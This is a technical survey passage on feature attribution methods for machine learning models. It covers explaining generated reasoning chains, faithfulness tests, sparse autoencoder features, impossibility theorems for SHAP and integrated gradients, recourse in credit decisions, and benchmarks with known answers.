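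A model can be trained to treat a special token as the missing baseline. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to fill in tokens that had been replaced with a mask token, so it learned what to predict when it has no information about a position. On average, its benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

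Using the mask token as a baseline resembles conditional removal. To fill in masked text well, a model must in effect average over the words that could plausibly appear there, given the visible words. A word that is obvious from context may therefore receive a low attribution even if the model used it. The method also doesn't help explain a model trained without masks.

### Explaining text that a model generates

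Most chatbots write one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so an attribution method can explain each choice as it would a classifier's output. But the model's input at each step includes the tokens it has already written as well as the prompt. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the answer may depend mainly on that reasoning.

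Given the prompt "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pencils. She gives away 5. How many are left?", a model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". An attribution for the second step may assign most of the credit to the 12 and hardly any to the boxes, although the 12 was calculated from the boxes. Keeping only the scores for the prompt, as is usual, therefore makes the boxes look unimportant.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit for earlier steps back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, works with any attribution method. It calculates how much each generated sentence depended on everything before it, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose this gives the following table for the pencils, leaving out the question itself:

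| | Boxes sentence | Gives-away sentence | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Second step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first step passes its 0.6 back in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1. The boxes sentence ends up with 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the gives-away sentence with 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Discarding the first step would instead have left 0.1 and 0.3, which ranks them the other way round. For longer texts, if $A$ is the matrix of these shares, one formula adds up the credit along every route:

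$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With a method that replaces one sentence at a time, coverage on the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.191 to 0.442. With integrated gradients on the larger Llama model, coverage fell from 0.160 to 0.151.

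Coverage favours attributions that spread credit evenly, which is a questionable standard when some sentences matter more than others. The inserted sentences were also easy to recognize, since each read "Unrelated sentence." A second test avoids both problems by deleting the top-ranked prompt sentences and measuring how quickly the original output becomes improbable. CAGE improved the average result in every comparison, but the gains were smaller, at 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other tasks for the larger models.

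Because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it can't show that a sentence made an answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the negative scores made the totals unstable. The rescaling also makes the scores for each step add up to 1, so it treats a step that depends strongly on the earlier text the same as one that hardly depends on it.

### A test that rewards leaving more text visible

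Deleting the top-ranked words entirely can leave text unlike the model's training data. To reduce this problem, Zhao and Shan proposed a test in 2024 that scales each attribution score to between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. One version keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros, and checks how well the original output is preserved. A second version uses the scores as the probabilities of removing words and checks how much the output changes.

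But an attribution with higher scores overall will keep more words in the first version. Huang and Chan (2026) demonstrate this with film reviews and a Llama model in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a result of 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089, while plain gradients kept 21 and got 0.087. By this test, random scores explained the model better than either method, because they left more of the review in the input.

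Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Suppose two words have scores of 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, and the target is 0.5. Taking square roots gives 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and preserve the words' ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarize the results by the area under the curve.

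With the correction, random scores had the lowest average on both the Llama and the Mistral model in the first version of the test, as expected. They averaged 0.427 on one model, where the eight real methods ranged from 0.459 to 0.505, and 0.365 on the other, where the range was 0.419 to 0.467. However, the real methods did better than random scores only when the test kept about half the words or more.

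The second version still doesn't separate real attributions from random ones. On one model, random scores got 0.779 and three of the eight methods did worse. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average at 0.919, but only because it got 2.398 on one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset it would be fourth. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the altered text is still unnatural, and because the correction raises scores to a power, the test no longer measures exactly the attribution that the method produced.

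### Features inside a language model

Another way to handle discrete words is to explain the output by something inside the model that varies continuously, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of many learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as praise. For any one text, most features have a value of zero.

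Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to such features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell positive from negative film-review sentences by their features, and computed SHAP values for both. As a check, they switched off features inside the language model and recorded how this changed its likelihood of predicting "wonderful" rather than "awful".

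They asked whether a feature's SHAP value for a particular sentence predicted this change better than its average over 2,000 sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they calculated rank correlations with the size of the change (importance) and with its signed value (direction):

| Classifier and features compared | Importance: per sentence; averaged | Direction: per sentence; averaged |
|---|---|---|
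| Linear, all | 0.414; −0.269 | 0.135; −0.158 |
| Linear, active only | 0.202; 0.285 | 0.144; −0.311 |
| Neural network, all | 0.345; −0.223 | 0.102; −0.239 |
| Neural network, active only | 0.077; 0.371 | 0.094; −0.438 |

When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the per-sentence scores ranked importance no better than the averaged scores for the linear classifier, and worse for the neural network. The per-sentence scores had seemed much better when inactive features were included, because switching off an inactive feature changes nothing and the averaged scores can't show which features are inactive in a given sentence.

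The per-sentence scores still indicated direction better than the averaged scores, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys this information. However, the correlations are weak, at 0.14 or less, and much of the gap arises because the averaged scores tended to indicate the wrong direction.

The SHAP formula suggests that this happens because signed SHAP values tend to cancel when averaged. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's mean in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly due to chance and its sign is nearly arbitrary. The average's size still reflects the coefficient's size and how much the feature varies, which would explain why the averages retained some information about importance.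 The same averages are used for all 100 sentences, so one unlucky set of signs would affect every correlation.

A single score per feature can carry information about direction if it doesn't come from such an average. In a related test, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each of 116 features inside the language model. The signed effects of these changes correlated at 0.410 with the linear classifier's coefficients and at −0.054 with the averaged SHAP values.

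They also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, per-sentence SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect thinly over many features. The baseline may also contribute, because an inactive feature is already close to its usual value of zero and so gets little credit.

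SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well with one another for the neural network, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the effects inside the language model were all below 0.3. This gap may arise partly because the attributions explain the classifiers, while the check measures the language model's behavior, which may rely on different features.

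## Five standard tables: do attributions predict what the model will do?

Anyone who can run a model on a table can test how a feature affects one prediction by changing its value and running the model again. Attributions would make this unnecessary if their scores already gave the answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two questions that people often use attributions to answer. A rejected loan applicant who wants recourse, meaning a change that would lead to a better decision, may ask whether raising a feature would raise the output. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the scanner brand in a table of patients, may ask whether the output responds to that feature at all.

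Both questions are about the model's behaviour near one input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to answer them any better than guessing would. In their experiments, the two methods seldom did much better than guessing.

### One score, three different functions

Suppose a model has a single feature, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, and the user wants to know how the output changes as the feature varies between 1 and 3. With only one feature, every complete method gives the same score, $f(2) - f(0)$. The table shows three functions that all output 2 at the input, with a straight line joining that point to each function's output at the baseline.

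| Output between 1 and 3 | Slope from 0 to 1 if $f(0) = 0$ | Slope from 0 to 1 if $f(0) = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises: $f(x) = x$ | 1 | −3 |
| Stays flat: $f(x) = 2$ | 2 | −2 |
| Falls: $f(x) = 4 - x$ | 3 | −1 |
| **Score for all three** | **2** | **−2** |

A user who sees a score of 2 or −2 can't tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or do nothing. Changing the function far from the input can produce any score without changing the function's behaviour near the input.

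With several features, completeness fixes only the total, so the way a method divides the credit could still carry useful information. The theorem therefore also requires the method to be linear. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, $f = a\,g + b\,h$, a linear method combines their scores with the same weights:

$$\phi_i(x, f) = a\,\phi_i(x, g) + b\,\phi_i(x, h)$$

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Linearity here is a property of the attribution method, and the model itself can be arbitrarily nonlinear. For a model that adds up one function per feature, both methods score each feature using only that feature's function, so one can repeat the trick in the table for every feature separately.

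The theorem assumes that the possible models include piecewise-linear functions that can change shape between the input and the baseline, as neural networks easily can. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Then, for any rule that turns the scores into a yes or a no,

$$\text{lowest rate of correct yes answers} + \text{lowest rate of correct no answers} \le 1$$

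where each rate is the lowest over all the models for which that answer is right. Guessing does equally well. Somebody who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time gets 70% of the yes cases right and 30% of the no cases. The proof covers SHAP with marginal removal and leaves conditional removal open.

Completeness and linearity can hold together, as they do in SHAP and integrated gradients, so the theorem does not show that they conflict. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would be a different kind of result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a result of that kind for rankings of strongly correlated features, but its proof relies on the existence of many equally good models rather than on what a single model does near an input.

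Gradients avoid the problem in the table. At an input of 2 they are 1, 0 and −1 for the three functions, because weak dependence means they are determined by the piece of the function that contains the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change. But an extra $10,000 of income is not a tiny change, and the function may change direction within that range.

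The three functions may look contrived, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered models drawn at random. For these models, the scores of complete and linear methods had the opposite sign to the feature's actual effect near the input between 25% and 50% of the time. The proof relies on a baseline with a mean of zero. When the error rate is below 50%, the scores can carry some information on average, but even 25% is high for somebody deciding which debt to pay off.

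### Ten networks for each table

The proofs cover worst cases and random functions, so they don't show how well attributions work on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets: five standard tables (wine, credit, chess, *E. coli* and abalone) and three image collections. They computed attributions for 20 examples per network and compared the behavior the scores suggested with what the network did when they changed a feature.

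They converted each score to a yes or no by checking whether it exceeded a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the share of yes cases a method labels correctly against the share of no cases it wrongly labels yes. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

SHAP and integrated gradients stayed near the diagonal for both questions in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables. This fits the theorem, since these three methods mainly reflect the model's behaviour near the input, while the two complete methods use a baseline that may be far away.

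The poor results may be partly due to how such a test uses the scores. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 2x$ and the average of $x$ is 0. Raising $x$ always raises the output, but the SHAP value is 2 for a row with $x = 1$ and −2 for a row with $x = -1$. Even for this model, no threshold on the raw score can recover the direction. If you know the model is linear, you can recover it exactly by dividing the score by the feature's value minus its average, which gives a slope of 2 in both rows. This works because a linear model can't change shape between the input and the baseline, which is also why the theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

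The experiment also tests SHAP and integrated gradients on something they don't measure. They divide the difference between the model's output and the baseline output among the features, and neither completeness nor linearity guarantees anything about how the output changes if a feature moves a little further. The experiment is still a fair test of how people use the scores, because lenders often take the reasons they send to rejected applicants from a list of the highest SHAP values.

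### How simple a model has to be

If attributions work for linear models and can fail for arbitrary ones, it matters where in between they stop working. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who knows what type of function the model is and what it outputs for one input. An explanation counts as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could still be. The paper uses Rademacher complexity, which is high when the functions in a set can fit random labels well.

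By this definition, gradients are not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. They aren't informative even for functions that stay very close to a straight line. For example, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its gradient ranges from −9 to 11. Integrated gradients would do well here, since moving from 0 to 2 changes the output by 2, to within 0.01. Neither method is safer in general, because gradients fail on functions that wiggle near the input and contributions fail on functions that bend further away. Gradients become informative if the user knows that their size is limited and that they change slowly between inputs.

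SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An input's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can give every data point its own tiny leaf, so it can fit any labels without changing its outputs at the other points that determine the SHAP values.

The same is true of additive models, which sum one function per feature, if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. Although SHAP recovers each feature's function exactly in such a model, a single SHAP value gives only the function's height at one point, and the three functions in the first table all have the same height there.

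SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points, but the proof requires at least $2^K$ points for trees of depth $K$. The mortality model from the health survey consists of 6,765 trees with up to four splits each. These could be merged into a single tree up to 27,060 splits deep, and a guarantee that requires $2^{27060}$ points has no practical use. "Informative" is also a weak standard, since an explanation can rule out some possible models without answering the user's question.

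Günther and colleagues take this as a reason to give users more than the scores. For example, a gradient is informative for any differentiable model whose gradients are limited in size, if users also get a guarantee that it changes slowly within a stated distance of the input. But establishing that guarantee requires access to the model.

### Asking the model directly

Someone with that access may not need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, running the model on many altered copies of the input and using the outputs to answer it. They prove that this method can reach any desired accuracy for any model. By their calculation, ten features require about 20,000 evaluations, which can be run in seconds on a small tabular model.

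But the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that no other way of choosing the queries could do much better. A model may respond to a feature only when the other features have particular values, so a complete answer has to cover the combinations. Even with two values per feature, ten features have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. An image has thousands of pixels, so an exhaustive search is infeasible.

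Narrower questions take much less computation. To learn what happens when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, you only need to try the values it could take. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, do this for credit decisions. They score a feature by the share of feasible changes to it that would turn a refusal into an approval.

One of their examples is a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor, and whom a made-up model refuses.

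| Change | Decisions | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the loans to 2, 1 or 0 | Approved, refused, approved | 2/3 |
| Find a guarantor | Approved | 1 |
| Change age | Not possible | 0 |

Filling in this table takes four runs of the model. The runs also show that paying off one loan works but paying off two doesn't, which a single score for the number of loans can't represent.

Cheon and colleagues describe a person in a real credit dataset for whom the four features with the largest SHAP values for a gradient-boosted model were all useless for recourse. The person couldn't change some of them, such as age, and changing others, such as the share of available credit in use, would not have altered the decision. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have altered it, and neither was among the top four. Cheon and colleagues chose this person to illustrate the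 problem, so the example doesn't show how common it is.

Responsiveness scores also have limitations. They measure the effect of changing one feature at a time, so an applicant whose scores are all zero may have no way to get approved or may need to change two features at once. The scores also depend on which changes the analyst counts as feasible. If the analyst allows any income up to a billion dollars, nearly all the permitted changes are enormous raises, and income could score close to 1 for someone with no realistic chance of earning enough. A high score also doesn't mean the change is easy, because a small raise counts the same as a huge one.

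### What people read into the scores

Most people who see an attribution can't query the model, so they have to draw conclusions from a list or chart. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor whose software predicts chronic heart disease. For a patient aged 43, the SHAP value for age is −0.22.

Günther and colleagues show a case where the score for age was positive for some of the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and negative for others, even at nearly the same age. So the doctor can't assume that similar patients of about the same age have similar scores. The scores add up to the model's output, so they can only be stable if the output is.

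A chart of many patients' scores against their ages helps readers avoid this mistake, but it doesn't reliably show how the model's prediction for one patient would change with age. In one of the paper's charts, the scores rise with age while the patient's own prediction falls. A rise in scores from −0.22 at age 43 to 0 at age 53 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53.

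A model with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose that ageing ten years raises the risk score by 10 for the 80% of patients without chest pain and lowers it by 5 for the 20% with it. The average effect is $0.8 \cdot 10 - 0.2 \cdot 5 = 7$. With marginal removal, the SHAP value for age moves by the mean of the average effect and the patient's own effect. For a patient with chest pain who gets ten years older,

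$$\Delta\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac12(7 - 5) = 1, \qquad \Delta\phi_{\text{pain}} = \tfrac12(-5 - 7) = -6$$

The score for age rises by 1, but the prediction falls by 5. The rest of the change is in the score for chest pain, which is on a different chart.

In an additive model this can't happen, because each feature's score depends only on that feature. The chart then shows the feature's whole function, up to a constant, so the doctor can read the effect of a change from the chart, though not from a single score. Few models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly additive among similar patients.

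To check this, Günther and colleagues vary the age of each of the 50 similar patients, run the model again, and draw the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines on the chart. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the chart as a guide to what the model would do. Otherwise, the chart shows only how the credit is divided. The method combines an attribution with direct querying, which the software's provider does because the doctor can't.

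A score of zero is just as easy to misread. If the baseline output in the first example were 2 instead of 0 or 4, all three functions would get a score of 0, including those that rise or fall at the input. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one, sometimes in the same prediction. Even Cheon and colleagues, who are critical of SHAP, repeat this common misreading. They list, as a property of attribution scores, that a feature with a score of zero can change arbitrarily without affecting the prediction.

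People also read attributions causally, as if changing a high-scoring feature in the world would change the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. Age then receives a score even though it is unrelated to the disease.

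Their simplest version has two features, where $X_2$ is independent of the target $Y$ and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features, which recovers $Y$ exactly. Suppose that all three quantities average zero and a patient has $Y = 3$ and $X_2 = 2$, so that $X_1 = 1$. The SHAP values are 1 for $X_1$ and 2 for $X_2$, so the feature that is unrelated to the target gets twice the score. What happens if $X_2$ rises to 4 depends on where the change takes place:

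| Change | $X_1$ | Model output | True outcome $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Edit $X_2$ in the table | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Raise $X_2$ in the world | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Direct querying can't correct this mistake, because it edits the table and would report an output of 5. To predict what the model will do after a real change, the analyst has to know which other features will also change. Cheon and colleagues allow for this in their method. For example, an applicant who waits to build up a longer account history will also be older when they apply again, so the program changes both values before it runs the model.

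Even then, the result is only a prediction about the model. An applicant who follows the advice may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. Haufe and colleagues consider it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the real outcome.

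## Synthetic tables: checking attributions against known answers

The correct attribution for a real loan applicant is unknown, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They can delete the highest-scoring features, retrain the model without them, or check that the scores change when the model does. They can also generate a table from a known formula and compare the scores with the answer the formula gives. The tests rely on different definitions of a good attribution, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

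### Deleting features from a row

A deletion test resets some of a row's features to a baseline and checks whether the scores predicted the change in the model's output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put many such tests into one formula, which they call infidelity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\,\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x-\delta)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

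Here $\delta_i$ is the amount by which the test lowers feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is the feature's score per unit, and the average runs over all the changes in the test. The lower the result, the better the scores predict the output.

Yeh and colleagues proved that which method has the lowest infidelity depends on how the test changes the input. Gradients have the lowest infidelity when the test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, occlusion when it resets one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values when it resets groups of features chosen at random with suitable probabilities. For example, $f = x_1x_2$ has an output of 6 at (2, 3). Resetting either feature to zero lowers the output by 6, which matches occlusion's contributions of 6 and 6. Resetting both also lowers the output by 6, which matches contributions that add up to 6, such as the Shapley values of 3 and 3.

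Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran into this problem with Quantus, a software package for testing attributions. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion to logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on 32 tables. One of their tests changes features and measures how well the attribution scores match the changes in the prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. They grouped the models by accuracy. For rows that all three models classified correctly, the group averages were 0.81 to 0.94 for occlusion, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. They suggest that occlusion did so well because it changes features in much the same way as the test.

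A second test, which deletes features in order of importance, hardly separated the methods, whose averages differed by at most about 0.04 within any group. KernelSHAP may also have used too few altered copies of each row. It used 200, while the tables had 93 features on average and one had 1,776.

LIME was the most stable method when Pereira and colleagues changed the inputs slightly. But a method can be stable without explaining anything. Yeh and colleagues point out that giving every row the same scores is perfectly stable. Pereira and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each attribution spreads credit across features, and found a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for a table with 4 features and 7.5 for one with 1,776.

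### Removing features and retraining

As with time series and text, deleting features can lower a model's accuracy just by making the inputs unrealistic. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on photographs from ImageNet. The network was 76.7% accurate on intact images, but only 0.5% accurate when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

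They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain. The analyst removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. In their 2018 experiments, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients or integrated gradients hurt accuracy no more than removing random pixels. They tested only photographs and one network design, so these results are not evidence about tables.

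Retraining creates a new problem because the test no longer measures the original model. As with refitting, removing a column that has a copy doesn't lower the new model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing increasing shares of the features, so that accuracy drops once the last copy is removed.

A good result also doesn't prove that the scores came from the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example in which two columns contain independent coin tosses and the label equals the first. One attribution ranks either column first, depending on the model it explains, so removing the top-ranked column sometimes leaves the informative one in place. A fixed ranking that puts the first column on top does better on the test, although it contains no information about any model.

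Song and colleagues found a similar effect in images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network, but it improved the remove-and-retrain result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing the pixels that a blurred map ranks highest takes out compact patches, which hides more of an object than removing scattered pixels does. Table columns have no spatial neighbours, so this bias shouldn't affect tables, but the two-column example applies to them directly.

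The pattern of removed features can also reveal the label, a problem Song and colleagues credit to earlier work. Suppose an attribution ranks bill depth first for one species of penguin and flipper length first for another. After the removal, a new model could tell the species apart by which column contains the average.

### Randomising the model

An attribution that stays the same when the model changes can't be explaining the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this in two ways. The first test randomizes an image network's weights layer by layer, as Arends and colleagues later did with ECGs. The second compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it memorized them.

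Gradients changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were random. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The signs of the attributions almost immediately became unrelated to the originals, but their magnitudes still traced the object's outline because both methods multiply by the input.

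Tables can have the same problem. If a table codes occupation as a set of 0-or-1 columns, each row has a zero in all but one of them, and gradient times input scores those zeros as zero for every model. Two unrelated models can therefore produce similar-looking attributions if the analyst ignores the signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that whether a method passes the check also depends on the task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the map may look right even for a random network. When they instead trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing, guided backpropagation passed the check. Conversely, plain gradients passed on photographs but failed on the ECGs.

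*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) applies the check to a network trained on tabular wine-quality data, and methods that work by removing features pass. But even a program that printed a network's weights in a scrambled order would pass, and Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

### Three tasks with known answers

The analyst who builds a synthetic table chooses the formula that produces the labels, and so can calculate how much each feature should matter in each row. The *AGOP-IxG* benchmark has three such tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Each row has a score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score after adding random noise.

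| Task | Scores of the three classes | Features used |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Three weighted sums of the same features | 5 |
| Sparse nonlinear | $\sin x_0 + x_1^2$; $\;x_2x_3 + x_4$; $\;\cos(x_0+x_1) + x_3^2$ | 5 |
| Interaction | $x_0x_1 + x_2$; $\;x_3x_4 + x_5$; $\;x_0x_3 + x_1x_4$ | 6 |

The benchmark repeats each task with four random seeds, and each seed produces a new table and a new neural network. The networks were about 92%, 85% and 84% accurate on the three tasks. A feature's correct score is the slope of the true function times the feature's distance from its mean. The benchmark then drops the sign and rescales the scores in each row to add up to 1.

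The table gives the rank correlation with the correct scores (higher is better), then the share of credit that went to features with a correct score of zero (lower is better).

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707; 0.066 | 0.516; 0.244 | 0.534; 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642; 0.160 | 0.511; 0.409 | 0.466; 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559; 0.245 | 0.403; 0.453 | 0.432; 0.526 |
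| Gradient times input | 0.521; 0.299 | 0.400; 0.461 | 0.431; 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696; 0.172 | 0.358; 0.619 | 0.230; 0.629 |

LIME fits a linear model around each row, so it does well on the linear task and badly on the interactions. SHAP also does worse on the interactions than on the linear task, but its drop is much smaller.

Part of the decline comes from the way the benchmark calculates the correlation. The correct answer gives every irrelevant feature a score of exactly zero, while a trained network gives each one a slightly different score. The ranks therefore can't match perfectly. If $t$ of $n$ features are irrelevant, the highest correlation that such scores can reach is

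$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{t^3 - t}{n^3 - n}}$$

The maximum is 0.76 for the linear task, where 15 of the 20 features are irrelevant. In the interaction task, each class's score uses only three or four features. If the known answer covers only the row's own class, as it does in the linear task, the maximum for the interaction task is 0.62 or 0.70. On that assumption, SHAP falls from 84% of the maximum in the linear task to roughly 70% in the interaction task, and LIME falls from 91% to about 35%.

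A more serious difficulty, as in the time-series benchmark, is that the answer key describes the true function, while the methods explain a trained network. The results for gradient times input show how much this matters. Because the features are standardized, this method applies the same formula to the network that the answer key applies to the true function, so its low scores must come from differences between the network and the true function, not from a faulty description of the network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including the random errors, and may well have used irrelevant features to do so. The benchmark counts only correctly classified rows, which excludes the network's most obvious mistakes, but the network's slopes can still be wrong in the remaining rows.

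A classifier can also be perfect without learning the three class scores. Its predictions depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same amount to all three leaves the predictions unchanged. In the linear task, a feature with a weight of 1.2 for every class can't affect which class scores highest, but it still gets credit in the answer key.

Scoring against the key also favours one way of dividing credit among features. For the class score $x_0x_1 + x_2$ with $x_0 = 1.5$ and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the slope times the distance from a mean of zero is 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so $x_2$ ranks last. Shapley values split the product between its two features, giving 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so $x_2$ ranks first. Even exact Shapley values for the true function would therefore be scored as partly wrong.

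The winning method belongs to the benchmark's only author, Raj Kiran Gupta Katakam. It starts with the gradients $g$ of all the training rows and averages their products:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_k\,g_k^{\top}$$

To explain a row, it drops the directions in which the gradients are usually small, multiplies the row's gradient by $M$, and then multiplies the result by the distance from the mean. This suppresses features that rarely affect the output, which is why the noise features get so little credit. It takes at most a tenth of a second for 1,000 rows, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP.

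But the method could hide the kind of exception that attributions for single rows are meant to reveal. Suppose feature A has a slope of 1 in every row, while feature B has a slope of 2 in one row out of a hundred and 0 elsewhere. In that one row, B matters twice as much as A, but multiplying the gradient (1, 2) by $M$ gives (1.04, 0.10), so B appears to matter a tenth as much. Blood protein in the mortality model is like B, because it greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. The benchmark's three formulas apply to every row, so they contain no such exceptions.

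Katakam also ran remove-and-retrain on two real tables, the Adult income data and a dataset on credit card default. Each method's score is the area under the accuracy curve as up to half of the features are removed, and lower is better. The five methods differed by less than 0.01 on each table, ranging from 0.394 to 0.401 on Adult and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data. AGOP-IxG came last on Adult and third on the credit data.

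This test can't evaluate the explanations of single rows, because it averages each feature's scores over the training data and then removes the same columns for everyone. Shuffling the attributions among clients would leave the averages, and therefore the result, unchanged. The credit data are also poorly suited to showing differences in accuracy. The network was 77.4% accurate with all its features, but about 78% of the clients in this dataset did not default, so predicting that nobody defaults would be just as accurate.

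### Networks built by hand

Setting a model's weights by hand ensures that it matches the known answers. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks this way for seven kinds of table, each with a known behaviour such as an interaction or two features that cancel out. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

Tests on networks with known weights can reveal software errors. In one of the hand-built networks, some features add the same amount to every class's score and so can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, should assign these features zero attribution, but in a widely used program its error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the program applied a normalization step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

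Knowing what a network computes doesn't determine how to divide its output among the inputs. In another of Lee and colleagues' networks, the weight of a number depends on a category. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 1 for young clients and by 3 for old ones, and an old client has a salary of 2. Lee and colleagues' answers would attribute 6 to salary, its full effect in the client's own category. The Shapley value of salary, measured from a young client with no salary, is 4, the average of its effects in the two categories (2 and 6). The remaining 2 goes to age. On the network of this type, integrated gradients matched Lee and colleagues' answers exactly, while a Shapley method had an error of 0.073, although it may have calculated the Shapley values correctly.

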